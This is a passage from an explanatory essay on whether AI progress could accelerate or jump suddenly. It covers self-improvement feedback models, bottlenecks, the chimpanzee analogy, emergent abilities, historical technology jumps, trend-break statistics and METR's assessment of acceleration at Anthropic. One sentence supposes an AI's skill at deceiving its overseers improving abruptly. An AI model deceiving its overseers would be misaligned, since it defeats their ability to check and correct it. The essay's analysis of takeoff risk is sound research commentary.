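| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | infinite | 32 |
| 5 | – | 512 |
| 6 | – | 8,192 |

With the minimum, speed no longer becomes infinite, but it still rises sixteenfold every year, compared with doubling every two years at the start. The two columns are identical until the minimum takes effect, so no measurement before then could tell them apart.

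Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum length for a cycle of improvement. Some cycles can take seconds, such as rewriting the software that surrounds a model and feeds it tasks. But these cycles cover a small part of what makes an AI better at research, and their gains would probably run out if nothing else changed. Improving a model's main training takes months, and inventing a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. He expects growth to speed up while AI shortens the cycles, then continue at a fast but steady rate, and eventually level off.

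This result weakens the most extreme version of Good's argument. But Ord observes that if AI research ran ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress, even if the shape of the curve never changed. Institutions that need several years to adapt would face much the same problem whether or not progress ever became infinite.

This also affects which measurements are worth having. Suppose ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Under the simple equation, this would suggest that r is above 1 and that ability will become infinite in a finite time, but Ord shows that the same pattern can continue forever without that happening. Companies would therefore learn more by tracking how long their cycles take and how much shorter they could become. Some measures can also reach infinity harmlessly. An AI that never failed at the tasks behind METR's time horizon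 would have an infinite time horizon, but only because it had mastered tasks of that sort.

### A reproduction number for AI research

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models AI research with a reproduction number instead of an exponent. It has three parts:

R = χa/σ

The gain a is how much an increase in AI's research ability would raise the productivity of later research if a laboratory could use everything the AI produced. The fraction χ (chi) is the share of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment to reach the next system. The hardening rate σ (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets harder as ability rises. The threshold is 1, as in the reactor.

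If a is 3 and σ is 2, a laboratory that uses half of its AI's potential contribution has an R of 0.75. If it learns to use 80%, R rises to 1.2. The AI is no more capable than before, but the laboratory has become better at checking the AI's work and building it into the next model. The threshold therefore need not coincide with any particular level of AI ability. A laboratory can also cross it with people still involved, because people can be part of an efficient loop.

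Progress can be fast even when R is below 1. If a laboratory doubles its spending on staff and chips, it finds improvements twice as fast, but it also uses up the easy ones twice as fast. In Burtsev's basic model these effects cancel in R, so more money speeds up progress without changing whether R is above 1. METR's November 2026 finding of roughly doubled progress at Anthropic, which *Iron Makes Iron* discusses, would not be enough to show that R had passed 1.

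Crossing the threshold may also go unnoticed at first, as in any loop with R just above 1. If R is 1.05 and each cycle takes half a year, the effect of an extra improvement takes at least seven years to double, however much the laboratory spends. Ordinary changes in budgets and staffing could easily hide growth that slow. If R is 2, the effect could double in as little as one cycle.

Burtsev simulated several cases with a fixed ceiling on ability. He placed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across a chosen set of tasks, halfway to the ceiling and superintelligence 80% of the way. With no feedback from AI to AI research, the simulation reaches AGI after 24 years and superintelligence after 96. Weak feedback that never lifts R above 1 shortens these times to about 21 and 74 years. Stronger feedback lifts R slightly above 1 for a while. R falls back below 1 well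 before AGI, but the times drop to about 13 and 25 years. In the most extreme case, AGI arrives after 4.5 years and superintelligence less than six months later.

Burtsev chose these parameters for illustration rather than estimating them from data, so the dates are not forecasts. The simulations do show that a loop can save decades without passing 1, and that a loop that passes 1 can fall back below it as ideas become harder to find.

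Laboratories can also cross the threshold together when none would cross it alone. Suppose each unit of improvement at one of two laboratories leads to 0.8 units of further improvement there in the next cycle. It also leads to 0.3 units at the rival laboratory, through published papers, shared software and staff who change jobs. Each laboratory alone would have a reproduction number of 0.8, and its gains would die out, but across the two laboratories each unit leads to 1.1 units in the next cycle, so the gains grow.

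Burtsev's simulation of an open research community works this way. Its three members put in 20% less effort than in his standard case, and each is below the threshold of 1 on its own. The community still gets from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years in a simulation of closed laboratories that share little. These numbers are also illustrative, but the point depends only on simple arithmetic. A regulator who checked each company separately and found it below the threshold could not conclude that the industry was below it.

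### The 15% test

Cunningham and colleagues tried to put real numbers into a condition of this kind. They use elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. In their basic model, better algorithms affect the pace of further improvement in two ways. They change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they make AI more capable, which helps with the research. Acceleration sustains itself if

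(elasticity of progress to algorithms) + (elasticity of progress to AI capability × elasticity of AI capability to algorithms) > 1

The first term is Jones's 1 − β, and the second is the loop that runs through AI. To estimate the second term, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into three factors whose product must exceed 1.

The first factor is the return to research, the ratio λ/β that Eth and Davidson call r. If progress is steady, this equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort have both been tripling every year, so they set the ratio at 1.

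The next factor is how much a given gain in algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In a comparison of models that used different amounts of computing power, about 2.7 times as much computing power went with a score 6.5 points higher. Assuming that algorithms 2.7 times as efficient would raise the score by the same amount, one ECI point requires roughly a 15% gain in efficiency.

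The remaining factor is the extra research effort that AI provides for each additional ECI point. With the other two factors at these values, it must be at least 15%. If one more point makes AI research 15% more productive, the next point arrives faster than the last did. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so on this estimate Anthropic would have met the condition if switching models had raised its research productivity by 15%.

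The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not shown that AI made engineers any faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Meeting the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain.

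Neither figure is reliable. The 9% depends on people's own estimates of their productivity, which Cunningham and colleagues think are very likely too high. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a doubling over the same 16 points would be only about 4% per point. Even an accurate figure for staff would overstate the effect on research as a whole, because experiments also need computing power, which faster staff do not provide. On the other hand, 9% is an average over more than a year, during which the gain per point has probably been rising, and the latest value matters more.

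The required gain of 15% is at least as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of yearly progress in algorithms that range from 1.5-fold to tenfold, depending on model size and which parts of development they cover. If research effort triples each year and algorithms improve tenfold, the required gain falls to about 7%, which is below the 9% estimate. If algorithms improve only 2.5-fold, it rises to about 18%. Faster growth in research effort would also raise it, and that growth may have sped up recently. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding work had grown 100-fold in six months.

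The comparison of 15% with 9% is therefore weak evidence that the loop was not self-sustaining on average over that period. It is much weaker evidence about the loop today, and changing one disputed input reverses the conclusion. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, thinks the gap is far wider and that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably too weak now but getting stronger.

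### What could keep the loop too weak

Davidson considers a shortage of computing power for experiments the strongest objection. AI researchers can propose any number of ideas, but testing them means training models, which takes chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside final training runs.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that an intelligence explosion requires AI to improve faster than ideas get harder to find, and also requires thinking to substitute fairly easily for experiments. Suppose a laboratory has one unit of thinking, or labour (L), and one of experiments (E), and its output is 2/(1/L + 1/E), so that each input depends heavily on the other. A hundred times more labour then raises output only from 1 to 1.98, and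 no amount of labour can raise it past 2. If labour could fully replace experiments, so that output was the average of the two, the same increase would raise output to 50.5. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure where AI research falls between these extremes, but in their later paper with Cunningham and others they call the result inconclusive.

Davidson replies that abundant AI labour could make much better use of the same chips. AIs could catch bugs before an experiment starts, stop it once the answer is clear, and spend weeks analysing the results. Some improvements, such as better prompts or better tools for a finished model, need few large experiments. These suggestions are sensible, but each has a limit. For example, if half of all experiments are wasted, eliminating the waste only doubles the number of useful ones.

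A related concern is that new algorithms may help only if models keep getting larger. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which algorithms beyond a certain quality bring no benefit until training runs grow to match. Automated research would then produce good ideas that couldn't be used until more chips were available. This dependence on scale would also undermine their 15% estimate, which treats better algorithms and more computing power as interchangeable.

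Long training runs could also slow the loop. Davidson answers that a laboratory making very fast progress would shorten them. If AIs had found improvements worth a factor of 10,000, a laboratory could train for one month instead of three and still get a factor of about 3,300. This seems right for gains that large, but shorter runs don't help a laboratory with modest improvements, and they don't remove Ord's minimum cycle.

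Computing power need not stay fixed, because more capable AI can earn more money, which pays for more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that this economic loop and the research loop reinforce each other, so growth can become explosive even when neither loop would be enough alone. The economic loop is slower, since companies have to find customers and build data centres, so growth that depends on it would give people more time to notice what was happening.

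Another possible bottleneck is human judgement, especially in choosing which problems are worth working on. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, suggest that AI agents do best on things like prompts and supporting software, where they can try many small changes and check each one cheaply. The main training of a large model is harder for them because testing each change takes a lot of time and money.

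If AI speeds up only some parts of the work, the remaining parts limit overall progress. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of building a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process free would halve the total cost, and further progress would then depend entirely on the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. During a spurt, the loop could meet their condition for self-sustaining acceleration and then stop meeting it.

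AI's judgement seems to be improving. Cunningham and colleagues describe an Anthropic test in which AI competed with human researchers at making decisions about AI research. Models released in 2025 won half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% of the time in April 2026. Picking the better of several next steps is a narrower task than deciding what a laboratory should work on for the next two years, but the result is evidence against treating judgement as permanently out of AI's reach.

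Training data could run short too. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains why some people expect AI to get around this in AI development. Computers can check whether code runs, so AI can generate many programming exercises and train on the ones with correct answers. This is harder for skills that computers can't score, so the loop could produce AI that excels at improving algorithms but is much less impressive at other tasks.

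The oldest objection is that ideas get harder to find. In industries from farming to computer chips, steady progress has taken more and more research effort. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found a similar pattern in AI, where each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. They also estimated a model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

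The objection that ideas get harder to find is well supported, but it shows only that β is above zero. Growth can still accelerate if λ is larger than β. In Davidson's "foom" example, growth accelerates even though every doubling takes more work than the one before. The cost per unit of progress has risen, but that money has mostly paid for human researchers and chips, so the trend doesn't show what would happen if each improvement also enlarged the research workforce.

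A "fizzle" can also be fast while it lasts. Davidson considers a case in which automation makes software progress ten times faster before diminishing returns slow it down. At the rate of improvement he was using in 2023, one year of this would make training about 10,000 times more efficient. He compares the gain in ability to the jump from GPT-2, which could barely keep a paragraph coherent, to nearly GPT-4. But this gain would start from an AI that could already do the work of the people who built it.

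## Do new abilities appear suddenly?

AI might change abruptly through feedback from AI research. It could also improve steadily, with people doing most of the research, and still reach a point where it can suddenly do much more than before. The best-known argument for expecting this comes from human evolution.

### Chimpanzees and humans

A human brain is three or four times larger than a chimpanzee's but otherwise differs little. It has a more developed prefrontal cortex and some different wiring, but no extra part for engineering that would explain why humans have flown to the moon. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, Yudkowsky and Soares infer from this that improvements in AI can probably cross a threshold too. *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, also from If Anyone Builds It, adds that nobody could have found the line between monkeys and a species capable of landing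 on the moon just by looking at the brains.

AI developers can easily make a model four times larger. GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and GPT-3 had 175 billion. Yudkowsky and Soares cite an unofficial estimate for GPT-4 that implies roughly thousandfold growth from GPT-2 in four years. That is about five fourfold increases, yet by their own account AI still hasn't got "all the way", so size alone evidently isn't enough. They suggest that something else may be missing, such as long-term memory or the ability to keep learning, and that an AI's abilities could leap once a company adds the missing piece.

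This is why they don't want to wait for clearer signs. Someone who ignored hominids for millions of years, until they were halfway to the moon, would have had two days left before they landed.

As they say, their main conclusion requires only that AIs keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass humans, whether or not there is a sudden jump.

### What evolution selected for

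In an influential reply, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for the ability to do science, so simple changes that would have made them much better at technology could go unused for a very long time. When circumstances changed and technological skill became useful, progress was fast because so many easy improvements were available. AI developers, by contrast, are always trying to make their systems more useful, so they should make the easy improvements as they go.

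A sprinter who takes up swimming may improve enormously in the first month. That shows how little the sprinter had swum before, not that swimming ability has a threshold.

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo tests this reply by asking why other animals never developed much culture, meaning knowledge that passes between individuals and accumulates. Christiano answers that evolution acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on what they know. Language is also useless without a listener who can trust the speaker. Ngo gives this explanation a 45% chance of being the most important one. He gives 40% to the idea that culture isn't very useful until a species is good enough at other things, and 15% to the idea that cultural skills are too complex for such species to acquire. The last two explanations, which total 55%, would both support a rapid rise in AI's abilities,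 though Ngo calls these numbers very rough.

Experiments by Lewis and Laland, which Ngo cites, suggest how culture could become useful abruptly. If each learner has a probability p of copying a skill correctly, a chain of people passing it on has an average length of 1/(1 − p), which is 10 people at 90%, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. Slightly better memory or attention therefore makes knowledge last much longer, which gives people more time to add to it. The same formula set the neutron count in Fermi's pile, where small changes also had large effects.

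Culture therefore makes a threshold in human history more plausible, but also makes that threshold a poor guide to AI. Most of what an animal learns dies with it, because genes can't carry it to the next generation. Language lets humans pass on what they learn, and language models benefit from this from the start because they train on a large part of what people have written down. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope rejects a related analogy, in which training produces an inner process that gains abilities much faster than training can add them, as human culture outpaced evolution. AI could still have a similar limit on retaining what is learned. If a model can't remember what it learned on earlier tasks, for example, removing that limit might have a large effect.

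Christiano's reply also assumes that developers won't overlook simple, powerful improvements for long. Ngo gives only a 30% chance that they will continually pursue all such improvements. *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, a comment on Ngo's essay, argues that this assumption is the part that matters, because simple changes to chimpanzees must have existed or humans would not have evolved. Researchers have missed important ideas before. Ngo points out that the field dismissed neural networks after Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons*. Today's AI systems also make oversights easy, because developers choose the training method and the goal, but an automatic procedure sets the model's parameters, and nobody understands the result in detail. Developers may also train on whatever is easiest to measure and hope that the skills carry over.

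*Foom & Doom 1* takes the idea of an overlooked improvement much further. It predicts a new kind of AI that needs very little computing power to train and could go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligent with perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research. The essay admits that this belief is unusual. Steady progress in language models neither refutes nor supports it, because the jump would come from a different kind of AI.

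Christiano's reply offers another explanation for the one case on which the evolutionary argument rests, which makes that case much weaker evidence. The reply works best for abilities that companies measure and sell. Ngo adds in its support that people can fill the gaps in an AI's skills, so an AI can be useful long before it is good at every part of a job, whereas a wild animal has to be good at everything it needs to survive. The reply applies less well to abilities that nobody is trying to improve. For example, an AI's skill at deceiving its overseers could change quickly while its usefulness rose smoothly.

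### Emergent abilities

Language models seemed to offer more direct evidence. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On some tasks, models scored no better than chance up to a certain size and then did much better. The paper concluded that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models. If so, a dangerous ability could also arrive with no sign of it in the previous model.

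In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring produced the jumps. A language model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or digits. Suppose that the probability of getting one token right rises smoothly with the number of parameters, N:

p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

Here c is a positive constant and α is negative, so p approaches 1 as the model grows. If an answer has L tokens and counts only when every token is correct, the score is roughly p^L. For a long answer, the score stays near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then climbs steeply, even though p increases gradually.

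"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the choice of scoring method can make abilities seem to appear suddenly, using arithmetic problems and the GPT-3 family of models. Giving credit only for completely correct answers made the ability to add four-digit numbers seem to appear abruptly. Counting the wrong digits in the same answers showed that the models improved smoothly with size. Adding more test questions showed that even the smallest models scored above chance, which shorter tests had been too coarse to detect.

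Schaeffer and colleagues then examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that other researchers had claimed on it appeared under just two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match. The other gives full credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option, so moving from 49% to 51% on a question with two options turns a failure into a success. When they rescored the answers of one family of models, LaMDA, by the probability placed on the right option, the jumps disappeared. They also created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsh enough rule.

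These experiments used models that are now several generations old. The arithmetic still applies because it depends on the scoring rule, not the model.

### When every step has to succeed

If a task has 50 steps and one mistake ruins the result, an AI that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task 0.5% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 60% of the time.

| Accuracy per step | Average mistakes in 50 steps | Success on a 5-step task | Success on a 50-step task |
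|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 59.0% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 2.5 | 77.4% | 7.7% |
| 98% | 1 | 90.4% | 36.4% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 95.1% | 60.5% |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 99.5% | 95.1% |

Schaeffer told Stanford HAI that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric. That is fair for a test that gives no marks for a nearly correct sum, but some real tasks are all-or-nothing however they are scored. A burglar who has to get through 50 locked doors and opens only 49 steals nothing. If a cyberattack or a weapon needs every step to work, the harm depends on the right-hand column of the table, and smooth progress in the left-hand column can make that harm go from very unlikely to likely within a few model generations.

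Schaeffer's result helps with prediction, because a researcher who measures accuracy per step can see the rise coming while success on the whole task is still close to zero. But to calculate when it will come, the researcher has to know how many steps the task has and how reliable the AI is at the hardest ones. Average accuracy can hide a weakness at a single step. Suppose an AI performs 49 of the 50 steps with 99% accuracy but always fails the remaining one. Its average accuracy is 97%, yet it never completes the task. If the next model also gets that step right 99% of the time, the average rises by only two percentage points, but success on the whole task jumps from zero to about 60%. The failed step is a small version of the missing piece that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

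The calculation also assumes that mistakes are independent and final. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that independence doesn't strictly hold even for tokens. An AI that checks its own work may recover from mistakes, so learning to check could cause a jump. If it catches and fixes nine mistakes out of ten, 90% accuracy per step becomes 99%, even if its first attempts are no better.

A low success rate can still be dangerous. An attacker whose AI succeeds 0.5% of the time and who can try 200 times without anyone noticing has a nearly two in three chance of succeeding at least once. A safety test with 100 attempts would more likely than not record no successes.

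Researchers still disagree about how much the scoring explains. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the 2023 paper did not fully dispel the idea of emergence. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, describes abrupt improvements on particular tasks and calls them inherently unpredictable. It also covers research that has found structured computations inside models, such as representations of arithmetic, that form spontaneously. A scoring rule can't create a structure inside a model, so this is better evidence of a change in kind than a steep curve on a test. However, finding such a structure in a finished model doesn't show whether it formed suddenly or gradually.

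The survey also discusses reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Extra training can shift these models from carrying out procedures to planning a strategy. The 2022 definition compared small models with large ones, so it misses abilities that come from a new training method or from more time to think. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still calls the suddenness of emergent abilities contested, and notes that measures such as token probability improve smoothly even when accuracy jumps.

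### Jumps in other technologies

If sudden leaps were common in technology generally, they would be less surprising in AI. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research project last substantially updated in 2020, looked for them in historical records. It measured each jump by how many years early the progress arrived:

size of jump = (new value − last value) / former yearly rate − years since the last value

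In the project's example, a quantity had been rising by 2 a year and stood at 600 five years ago. A new invention takes it to 800. At the old rate, that increase would have taken 100 years. It took 5, so the jump is 95 years. For exponential trends, the researchers compared growth rates instead.

They examined 38 trends in about 21 areas and found 88 jumps of at least ten years, of which 39 were of at least a hundred. Many of these came from sparse or erratic data, where no forecast would have been reliable. Only ten events caused a jump of a hundred years or more that clearly broke an established trend. These are five of them:

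| Event | Measure | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
| Nuclear weapons | Explosive energy per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Ship size | about 400 |
| The ceramic YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | Highest temperature for superconductivity | 140 |

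About a third of the trends (32%) contained at least one of these large, clear jumps. That share is much higher than it would be for ordinary trends, because the researchers went looking for jumps. They gathered about ninety suggestions by asking on social media, offering a bounty and searching online for images of abrupt graphs, according to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. AI Impacts therefore treats its results as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump.

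As with language models, the size of a jump can depend on the measure. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, notes that the first telegraph cable took 16 hours to send a 98-word message. The cable was a huge advance for short messages, but a ship was faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. The assumed shape of the trend matters too. Ship sizes had been growing faster and faster, on a curve that headed towards infinity in the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. Ship sizes then stopped following the curve, and on many measures nobody built a larger ship for forty years.

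Gradual progress can produce a real jump, as it did in the speed of Atlantic crossings. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane was about as fast as an ocean liner but could fly only a few hundred feet. Aeroplanes then improved in speed and range, but the gains in speed did not affect the transatlantic record until an aeroplane could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When Alcock and Brown made the crossing in 1919, they travelled around four times as fast as the record liner. Anybody following the range of aeroplanes could have predicted this jump. Grace makes a similar point about the first intercontinental missiles, whose jump in speed was foreseeable from the progress of rockets.

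Nuclear weapons are a less clear case. They depend on a chain reaction with a physical threshold, but they also used a newly discovered source of energy, and the United States spent the equivalent of about $23 billion developing them. Two contributors to *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* disagree about whether the physics entirely explains their suddenness. One thinks it doesn't, because scaling up the production of uranium and plutonium was also part of the technological progress.

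Grace's results give some support to Christiano's view that progress is smoother where people are trying hardest. Features of products, such as the size of a ship or a gun's rate of fire, averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, compared with 0.7 for everything else. Measures of a technology's main purpose jumped less often than measures of secondary features. But Grace lists the effect of effort as a question still to investigate. Ngo doubts that AI will follow the pattern of other technologies, because its computing power has been growing exponentially. A new idea could have a much larger effect if researchers already have enormous computing power when they find it.

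The study included two AI trends, chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and error rates in an image-recognition contest from 2010 to 2012, and neither had a jump of ten years or more. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because measuring jumps in years of progress makes them hard to find in a fast-moving field. If a quantity doubles every six months, an overnight thousandfold increase is ten doublings, or five years of progress, and wouldn't count. Only a millionfold increase would reach the ten-year minimum. AlexNet, the neural network that won the image contest in 2012, was a few years ahead of its trend, which is a long time in AI.

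Grace also found that the rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and that in 14 of those at least one sharp change coincided with a jump. She warns that this was a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a sudden jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

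## Has AI progress already changed pace?

In 2026 several researchers concluded that AI progress had sped up, which means they were claiming a structural break in the trend. Noisy data can look like a break when the trend hasn't changed, so the claim needs a test.

### Testing for a break

The usual test fits one straight line to the readings, then a line with a bend in it, and compares how closely each one fits. The bent line can never do worse, because it can always copy the straight one by not bending. A fair comparison therefore has to penalise the extra freedom. One common way is the Bayesian information criterion, which gives each line a score:

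score = n ln(S/n) + k ln(n)

Here n is the number of readings, S is the sum of the squared distances between the readings and the fitted line, and k is the number of quantities the analyst fits to the data. The model with the lower score is preferred. A straight line has a k of 2, for its level and its slope. Adding a bend raises k to 3, for the second slope, or to 4 if the analyst also estimates the date of the bend from the data.

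Suppose that with 12 readings S is 60 for the straight line and 40 for the bent one.

| Line | k | S | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 2 | 60 | 24.3 |
| Bent, at a date named in advance | 3 | 40 | 21.9 |
| Bent, at a date chosen from the data | 4 | 40 | 24.4 |

Adding a bend to the straight trend line reduces the squared error by a third, however the date of the bend was chosen. The line with the bend is the better model if there was a reason to name that date beforehand, but it is slightly worse than the straight line if the analyst searched the data for it.

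Even this penalty may be too small. If a test gives a false alarm 5% of the time, running it at 20 independent dates gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real chance is lower, but still well above 5%. A more careful analyst generates thousands of artificial series with no break, searches each one for its best bend, and counts how often the improvement is as large as the one found in the real data.

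Successive AI models from one company share training data and methods, so five high scores in a row may all result from one good training recipe rather than being five separate pieces of evidence.

### The choice of scale

The Elo scale rates chess players so that a lead of d points means odds of 10^(d/400) to 1 of winning, if we ignore draws. Suppose a program gains 100 points a year on an opponent who never improves.

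| Year | Lead in Elo points | Odds of winning | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −800 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 4 | −400 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 12 | 400 | 10 | 91% |
| 16 | 800 | 100 | 99% |

The rating rises in a straight line, the odds grow exponentially, and the share of games won speeds up and then slows down. All three columns describe the same program, so anyone who says its progress is accelerating has to specify the scale.

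A sharp bend survives a change of scale better than a gradual curve does. Stretching the vertical axis smoothly multiplies the slopes just before and just after the bend by the same number, so the ratio between them stays the same. If the program's yearly gain suddenly doubled to 200 points, its odds would also start growing twice as fast at that moment. But researchers usually compare averages over months or years, which depend on the scale. In the table, the odds rise by 0.09 in the first four years and by 90 in the last four, a thousand times as much, even though the rating rises at a constant pace.

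The same caution applies to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Cunningham and colleagues treated 6.5 points as equivalent to about 2.7 times as much computing power. At that rate, a steady gain of 15 points a year is equivalent to multiplying computing power by roughly ten every year, so a straight line on the ECI is exponential growth when measured in equivalent computing power.

### The public record

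METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gives several doubling times for the time horizon, depending on where the fit begins. The right-hand column converts them to yearly growth.

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

A real speed-up would produce this pattern, though the three periods overlap and the last covers only about two years of models. The large differences also show how much the result depends on the starting date. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the update, estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024.

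The commentary also predicts that the pace will fall back in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable fraction of spending on computing power. A company that raises this share from 1% to 50% uses fifty times as much computing power for reinforcement learning, on top of any growth in its total, but it can do that only once. After that, this use can grow little faster than the total, so the faster trend was temporary if the rising share was its main cause.

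METR has too few long tasks to settle whether AI progress has changed pace. In December 2025 it measured Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an upper limit of more than 20 hours, which it attributed to limited data. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports only 14 samples. A month later, the same model scored 5 hours 20 minutes on a revised set of tasks. The choice of success rate matters even more. The model set a record at a 50% success rate, but at 80% its horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models. By May 2026 METR considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The newest models had reached that limit, so this series can't show whether the pace changed again during 2026.

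Epoch AI's index has no such ceiling yet. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch found that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, up from 8 before, an increase of about 90%. The rate has since been steady. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and its GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. The best public models' scores therefore have one plausible break, in 2024, and no obvious second one.

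Progress at the frontier can speed up even if no company does, because a faster company may overtake a slower one. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a similar effect in revenue. The combined revenue of the frontier companies he charts grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so Anthropic's share of the total was rising. If one company starts with 90% of revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 10% and grows tenfold, the total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third. Todd asks whether Anthropic can maintain its growth rate once it makes up most of the total. If it can, the acceleration in total AI revenue will last.

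### What METR found at Anthropic

Public scores leave out models that a company uses internally but has not released. The main evidence for a second break comes from such models and appears in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026.

METR's team worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staffing data and internal surveys, and let them interview about 15 employees. It withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR accepts no payment from AI companies for such work, though they give it access to their models.

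The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They disagreed among themselves, and wrote that a true figure near 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them. Most of that comparison period falls after the break that Epoch found in April 2024, so a doubling would come on top of that break.

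The confidence interval doesn't cover every choice METR made. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. The 1.4 figure could mean that the rest of the industry has sped up less, or that Anthropic was unusually slow before, which METR lists among the reasons its estimate may be too high. If Anthropic's earlier rate was a fifth below normal, a 1.9-fold increase is only about 1.5-fold relative to normal.

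METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and thinks other causes played a larger part in late 2025. The 80% is a share of the increase in pace, not the share of research done by AI. If the pace has gone from 1 to 1.9, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it Anthropic would still be moving slightly faster than before. Staff told METR that AI speeds up their work mostly by assisting them, though there were signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

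Employees' own estimates were much higher. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and one person's speedup isn't the same as the company's. But the two numbers are compatible. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would go about twice as fast.

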